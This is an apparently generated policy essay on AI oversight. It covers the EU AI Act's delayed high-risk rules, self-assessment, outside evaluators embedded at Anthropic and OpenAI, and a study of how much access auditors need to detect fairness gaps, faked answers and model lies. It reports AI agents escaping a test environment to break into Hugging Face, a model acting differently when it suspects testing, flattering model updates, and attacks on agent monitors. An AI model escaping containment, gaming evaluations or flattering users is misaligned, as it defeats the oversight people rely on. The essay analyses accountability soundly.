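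Providers can also decide that a system on the Annex III list isn't high-risk because it poses no significant risk, for instance if it only does a narrow clerical task. They must document their reasons and register the system in an EU database. Unlike New York's law, this at least gives regulators a list of companies to question. *EU AI Act Update* (Cooper, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commission published draft guidelines on classification in June 2026.

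### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that July by adopting the Digital Omnibus on AI. The table gives the main dates from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Date | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on post-market monitoring |
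| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The start date for the chapters on monitoring and incident reports is still August 2026. But these chapters apply to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply yet, so the chapters should have little practical effect before December 2027.

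The exemption for older systems matters more than the delay. A provider that lawfully sells a single copy before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. For example, a vendor that first sells a hiring tool on 1 December 2027 could still sell it to new employers in 2035 without a conformity assessment, while a rival that launches a day later would need one. Vendors therefore have a reason to launch early and avoid major improvements, though most will probably want to update their software before long.

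The EU attributed the delay mainly to missing standards and unprepared national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published their first standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, only in October 2026.

Critics object to the amendments for opposite reasons. The civil-society group ECNL complains in *AI Omnibus* that the Commission proposed them without a proper impact assessment and consulted mainly companies. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes are mostly cosmetic and achieved only a delay.

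The amendments also replaced a planned binding template for monitoring plans with a voluntary one. This lets providers adapt monitoring to their product, but New York's experience with test data suggests that some will do very little monitoring.

The high-risk duties are almost entirely untested. No one yet knows whether providers will find faults in their own products, whether regulators will read the files, or whether a fundamental-rights assessment will ever stop a public body from using a system. Incident reporting may work better for some harms than for others. A provider will probably hear about it if a medical device injures someone. But bias usually shows up only when somebody compares groups, and the patients whom the hospital software passed over could not have known there was an incident to report. To detect bias, monitoring would have to include comparisons between groups.

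### What repeated assessments could add

A single audit's findings can go out of date quickly, as the cases in Amsterdam, Barcelona and Cook County showed. Canada's directive can give the public a statement, made before launch, of what a department thought could go wrong. If the department later publishes how the system performed, as the directive also requires, outsiders can compare the two.

The AI Act could allow a better comparison, because the provider must both keep a list of foreseeable risks and report serious incidents. A regulator with both records could measure how well companies foresee harm, which hardly anyone has done. It could also notice when several deployers report the same fault, since each deployer sees only its own cases. The public would learn less than in Canada because the provider's file stays confidential, though public bodies generally have to put a summary of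 their fundamental-rights assessment in the EU database.

### The objection to self-assessment

Both laws leave most of the judgement to an organisation that wants to use or sell the system. In Canada, the department scores its own project and picks its own reviewer. Under the EU Act, the provider decides which risks are foreseeable, how much of each is acceptable and whether the system has passed. The same conflict of interest weakens internal audits, and a legal duty doesn't remove it. Under similar rules, OpenAI could probably have approved its own April 2025 update.

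The first of three main arguments for self-assessment is cost. The EU says that compliance has already proved more burdensome than it expected, and the amendments offer smaller companies a simplified documentation form. Paying an outside certifier for every system would cost more, and much of the money would go toward certifying products that are fairly safe.

A better argument for letting providers assess their own systems is that outsiders lack the expertise. According to the AI Act's preamble, the Act limits the role of professional certifiers at first because they know product safety but have little experience with the different risks of systems on the Annex III list. The first audits of large platforms support this caution, since the audit firms declined to judge the algorithms. An outside review by people who can't assess a hiring model could do more for the vendor's reputation than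 for applicants. But outsiders won't gain experience if nobody hires them, so their inexperience is a reason to start outside assessment with a few kinds of system rather than rely on providers indefinitely.

The last argument for internal assessment is speed. Providers may update software every few weeks, and waiting for outside approval could delay repairs as well as new features. Insiders can repeat a test the same day. This is a good reason to let them handle small updates, but a weaker one for a first launch, when a delay of a few weeks is short compared with years of use on real people.

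Regulators could keep most of these advantages by checking a random sample of self-assessments. If they examined one system in twenty each year, a company with ten systems would have about a 40% chance of at least one check (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). A company that expects an expert to read its self-assessment has more reason to be honest in it. If a check revealed a breach of the high-risk rules, regulators could use their existing powers to fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and order it to withdraw the system.

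The 2026 amendments also let the EU's AI Office appoint independent auditors for the systems it supervises. It mainly supervises systems built by the same company as their underlying general-purpose model, and AI inside the largest platforms and search engines. For the platforms, though, the AI Office is supposed to start from the risk assessments and audits they already produce under the Digital Services Act, including audits in which the auditors gave no opinion.

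## Outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies

The EU's AI Office may appoint independent auditors, who would have legal authority. In the United States, Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily started to admit outside evaluators. An embedded evaluator works for an outside organisation but does the job inside an AI company, with access to unreleased models and internal records. The aim is for evaluators to remain independent of the company while assessing its models as early as insiders can.

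Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI on 12 September.

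### A breach before any release

Outside evaluators have usually received a nearly finished model shortly before its public release. For example, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and could read the model's written reasoning on only two of those days.

Testing the final version of a model is too late for some harms. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a final version could have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

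*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an outside investigation in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. The investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published the findings in August 2026.

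Agreeing on questions beforehand is a sensible way to use six days, but it gives the company a say in what the public will learn. Cotra (2026), a METR employee, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the team tried to publish enough evidence for readers to judge the incident themselves. The report included an appendix on methods, but not the team's prompts or code. Cotra thinks a careful reader's interpretation "is about as good as mine", but neither of them can interpret evidence that the investigators never saw.

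California's frontier AI law, SB 53, did not require OpenAI to report the breach. Goyal and colleagues explain that developers must report only "critical safety incidents", which the law defines narrowly around death, bodily injury, and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. Breaking into another company's computers doesn't meet that threshold by itself. The law therefore leaves out near misses, which investigators could learn from before anyone gets hurt.

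### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators*. On 16 November, OpenAI announced four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, the non-profit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. The table compares the three arrangements with the most public detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
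| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team and length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Subject | Risk assessments of Anthropic's models | Whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | "Employee-like" | Limited by agreed rules; covers training, tests and use inside the company | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
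| Company's power over the report | Can redact but not veto | Can redact and ask for a delay | Can ask for redactions; no results on internal-only models |

Anthropic gave the METR team company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also uses SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Its criteria for independence exclude evaluators who own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

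*Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out OpenAI's general terms for outside assessors. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. The terms also cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions for its team: whether training encourages models to subvert control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI's own staff use the models, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. An evaluator working outside OpenAI could hardly answer the third question.

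The most detailed terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce's staff can read the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that a model is safe. They can also run some of their own tests. OpenAI decides whether to grant their requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

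Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each team member and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings.

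The restriction on internal-only models is the weakest part of this agreement. If Transluce finds something alarming in such a model, the public won't read about it in the report. Transluce will examine at least one internal-only model, and the Hugging Face breach showed that a model can do harm before release.

OpenAI's pilot also gives less access than Altman had promised. Transluce says its access "is not comparable to" an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the pledge. Mowshowitz agrees but welcomes the pilot because OpenAI picked credible partners and acted voluntarily. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow up with broader and deeper access in early 2027, so the pilot may be a first step towards what Altman promised.

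### What METR could publish

METR had worked with these companies before anyone promised employee-like access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR also lists two exercises in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking a company's system for monitoring its AI agents, at Anthropic in March 2026 and at OpenAI that October. The outsiders found new vulnerabilities in both systems, which no outsider with only black-box access could have tested.

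METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report show how the terms changed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the older terms. They saw only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could redact or veto their review. It did neither, although METR made small changes after Anthropic commented.

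In November METR published two documents based on much deeper access. By then Anthropic could only redact, and METR could disclose that it had done so. Anthropic redacted one of the two heavily. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

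So METR could publish all its evidence when it had seen little, but had to leave out most of its best evidence when it had seen a lot. A company has few secrets to protect from a reviewer who reads only a prepared report. Deeper access improves the evaluator's judgement, but the public has to take more of that judgement on trust. METR tried to reduce this problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

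Anthropic's reason for the redactions is fair, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up AI research could help a rival. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to interpret it. Other scientists can't help settle such questions without seeing the evidence.

In the second document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it disagreed about an early warning threshold, which it thought those models might plausibly have crossed at the time. METR thus published a finding that Anthropic presumably didn't welcome, but it did so 113 days after 15 July, which shows that even an outside evaluator with deep access can report its findings late.

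### How much access does an audit need?

Only a few organisations can be embedded in a company, and most auditors will continue to work from outside. Goyal and colleagues tested how much the outsiders lose. They simulated audits in which they already knew the right answer, and varied three resources:

- Access. At the lowest level, the auditor sees only the model's answer. The next level adds numbers that show how confident the model was. Higher levels add the hidden layers, which are the intermediate calculations between the input and the answer.
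- Data, meaning how many queries the auditor can make or how many conversations it can examine.
- Compute, meaning the size of the auditor's own software. The auditor in each simulation was a probe, a small neural network trained to carry out the audit.

They ran every combination 64 times on three tasks.

| Task | Models audited | Data | Size of the probe (parameters) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
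| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect lies | 4 language models | 100 to 3,000 conversations per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

**Fairness gaps.** A classifier here is a program that gives a yes or no answer, such as whether to invite an applicant to an interview. Its fairness gap is the difference between its average predictions for two groups:

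fairness gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

The researchers trained some classifiers to have small gaps and others to have large ones, and measured how far the probe's estimates were from the truth. Enlarging the probe cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. Asking more questions cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. Access to more of the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

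The reason is mostly statistical. If an auditor asks *n* yes-or-no questions, half about each group, and compares the average answers, the standard error of the difference is at most about 1/√n, which is 0.10 for 100 questions and 0.01 for 10,000. The gap is a difference in the model's answers, so an auditor who collects enough of them can measure it without looking inside the model. This is also why black-box access was enough for Gender Shades.

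In the second task, the developer cheats: when the auditor asks about one input, it reports the model's answer to another. In a hiring audit, for instance, a vendor might return the result for a similar applicant whom the model had treated differently. The researchers chose substitutes that would be hard to spot.

The probe's score measures how well it separated manipulated answers from honest ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given only the model's final answers, the probe scored about 0.50 no matter how much data or compute it had. Adding the confidence figure raised the average score by 0.08. The hidden layer closest to the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer closest to the input 0.05, bringing the average to about 0.69. The probe therefore needed access to more than the final answers to do better than guessing, but even with that access,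 detection wasn't reliable on average. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model, and a larger probe rarely helped.

Black-box access is enough to measure a fairness gap only if the answers are genuine. Guidehouse faced the same limit because it relied on totals that Meta supplied. One defence is for evaluators to avoid being recognised. Microsoft, IBM and Megvii learned about Gender Shades months after the test, so they could not prepare special answers for it. An embedded evaluator can't test in secret, so it has more need to see the system's internals.

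The third task, on lies, used four openly available language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters, made by Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Some instructions asked the model to say truthfully whether a statement was true, and others told it to deceive the user. The researchers counted a reply as a lie if a model told to deceive gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction.

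Access to a single hidden layer, the one closest to the output, raised the score by 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. Data could make up for some of the missing access but usually not all:

| | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Results differed considerably between models. With only the text of the reply, the score was 0.91 for Google's Gemma but 0.78 for Mistral's model, the only one for which more data could replace access to the hidden layers. A rule that sets minimum access based on one model could therefore be wrong for another.

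The probes also scored lower on kinds of lies they had not been trained on, such as a model denying that it knew the answer to a dangerous question. The average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind of lie, two of the probes did no better than guessing. More training data usually made the results on new lies slightly worse, apparently because the probe then fit its training examples too closely.

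### From simulated audits to real ones

The fairness result probably carries over best, since the statistics are the same for small and large classifiers. But the simulated classifiers used five inputs and invented data, and the auditor could query them freely, which New York's auditors often can't do with the systems they audit.

The results on lies are a less certain guide. Goyal and colleagues could train their probes because they knew which replies were lies. An auditor at OpenAI or Anthropic would not know this for an unreleased model, and would be looking for deception that nobody had told the model to produce. The auditor's results may therefore be closer to the lower score of 0.67 than to 0.98. Some of the published curves also show the best of 64 runs, chosen by performance on the test data, whereas an auditor would not know which run to trust. But a better method than these probes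 might reveal more with the same access.

A larger difference is that "access" in the study means access to a model's internal calculations, while METR and Transluce also get documents, test records and, in METR's case, a desk near the people who made the decisions. The most important fact in the audit of hospital software was that the developers had trained it to predict cost, which an auditor could have learned from one sentence in a design document. Goyal and colleagues suggest adding documents, logs and the length of an audit to later versions of the experiment. They also cite an earlier exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

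They suggest that auditors and companies could bargain. For example, an auditor who can't see a model's internals might accept being allowed many more queries instead. That seems a good trade for a fairness audit, but not if the auditor suspects the company of faking its answers.

### OpenAI's reviews and the White House deadlines

OpenAI has also added its own checks. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, it said that a model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. It supports these decisions with safety cases, the documented arguments that Transluce will be able to read.

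Reviewing a model before staff use it is better than reviewing it only before release, because a model can do damage from inside the company. Even that review might have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test environment. Employees also conduct these reviews, so they have the usual conflict of interest. Despite its testers' doubts, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update in 2025 that flattered users. The problem was more with how the company weighed the evidence than with a missing meeting.

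The US government has also asked for outside checks but has not made them compulsory. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord originally had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out the deadlines the companies agreed to that December.

By 31 December 2026, each company is to:

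- form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models;
- hire an external auditor;
- announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.

By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

These deadlines are for starting work, and no date is set for the auditors to finish. The commitments remain voluntary and, as Stan lists them, do not guarantee auditors a minimum level of access, a right to publish or the power to delay a release. A company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract on December 31 with a firm that has never examined a frontier model. Each company hires its own auditor, so these will be commissioned audits, like those under New York's law and the Digital Services Act. Auditors under those laws could at least check companies against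 a legal duty, whereas here the companies will write the internal standards a month after they hire the auditors.

Cotra has a more basic doubt about auditing in this field, because there are no settled methods yet for measuring whether an advanced AI system would try to escape human control, and companies' claims about it are too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Rival companies could then copy what works, scientists elsewhere could join the debate, and everyone could see which evaluators do good work. This argument is persuasive for loss of control but less so for simpler promises, because even before the science matures, an auditor can check whether a company ran the test it promised.

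### Can an embedded evaluator stay independent?

Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is too close to the company, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that the rules for financial auditors would generally treat someone who had lived with or dated the people they audit as having a conflict of interest. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, so some of these ties are hard to avoid. Companies and evaluators could still apply the auditors' rule to individuals and keep anyone with a close tie off the team.

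METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the warning threshold is some evidence against capture. The evidence is fairly weak because METR also concluded that the risk had been low, so the disagreement did Anthropic little harm. A better test will come when an embedded evaluator wants to publish something that would delay a profitable model.

Money may be a smaller problem here than in other commissioned audits. Transluce takes no fee, and METR shouldn't need one, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR's independence also depends on who gave the money, however. Evaluators who hope for deeper access later still have a reason to be agreeable, much as paid auditors do when they hope for another contract. Transluce's promise to report what OpenAI refused partly remedies this, because a company that cut off a critical evaluator would have to do so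 publicly.

Gyges's third point is the hardest to answer. Bank supervisors can stay in a bank that objects to them because the law put them there, whereas METR and the four assessors at OpenAI work inside AI companies by invitation. None of the published terms gives them the power to stop a model, and METR has not always wanted that role. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it was auditing anyone or providing meaningful oversight.

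Keeping evaluators outside AI companies would protect their independence but limit what they could find out. They could still measure bias in released products well if they had enough data. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports. Outside tests are the easiest to repeat. But outsiders would learn about another breach like the one at Hugging Face only when the company involved chose to tell them. Short outside tests are also getting harder to interpret. When Apollo Research tested Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the model misbehaved less than its predecessors, but its output more often referred to the possibility of a test. In one case the output included a greeting to the "evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". Apollo Research therefore had less confidence that the improvement was real.

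On balance, outside evaluators with deep access are worth having. They have already found weaknesses that evaluators without such access couldn't have found, and one has contradicted the company it was evaluating in print. Their position would be much stronger if a regulator chose them and guaranteed their access, so that a company couldn't remove them after an unfavorable report. Confidentiality would still need a separate solution. One possibility is to give the full evidence to a government body with technical staff, as Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a committee of OpenAI's own board. Outside scientists still wouldn't see the full evidence, but at least someone other than the company's directors and the evaluators it invited would have read all of it.
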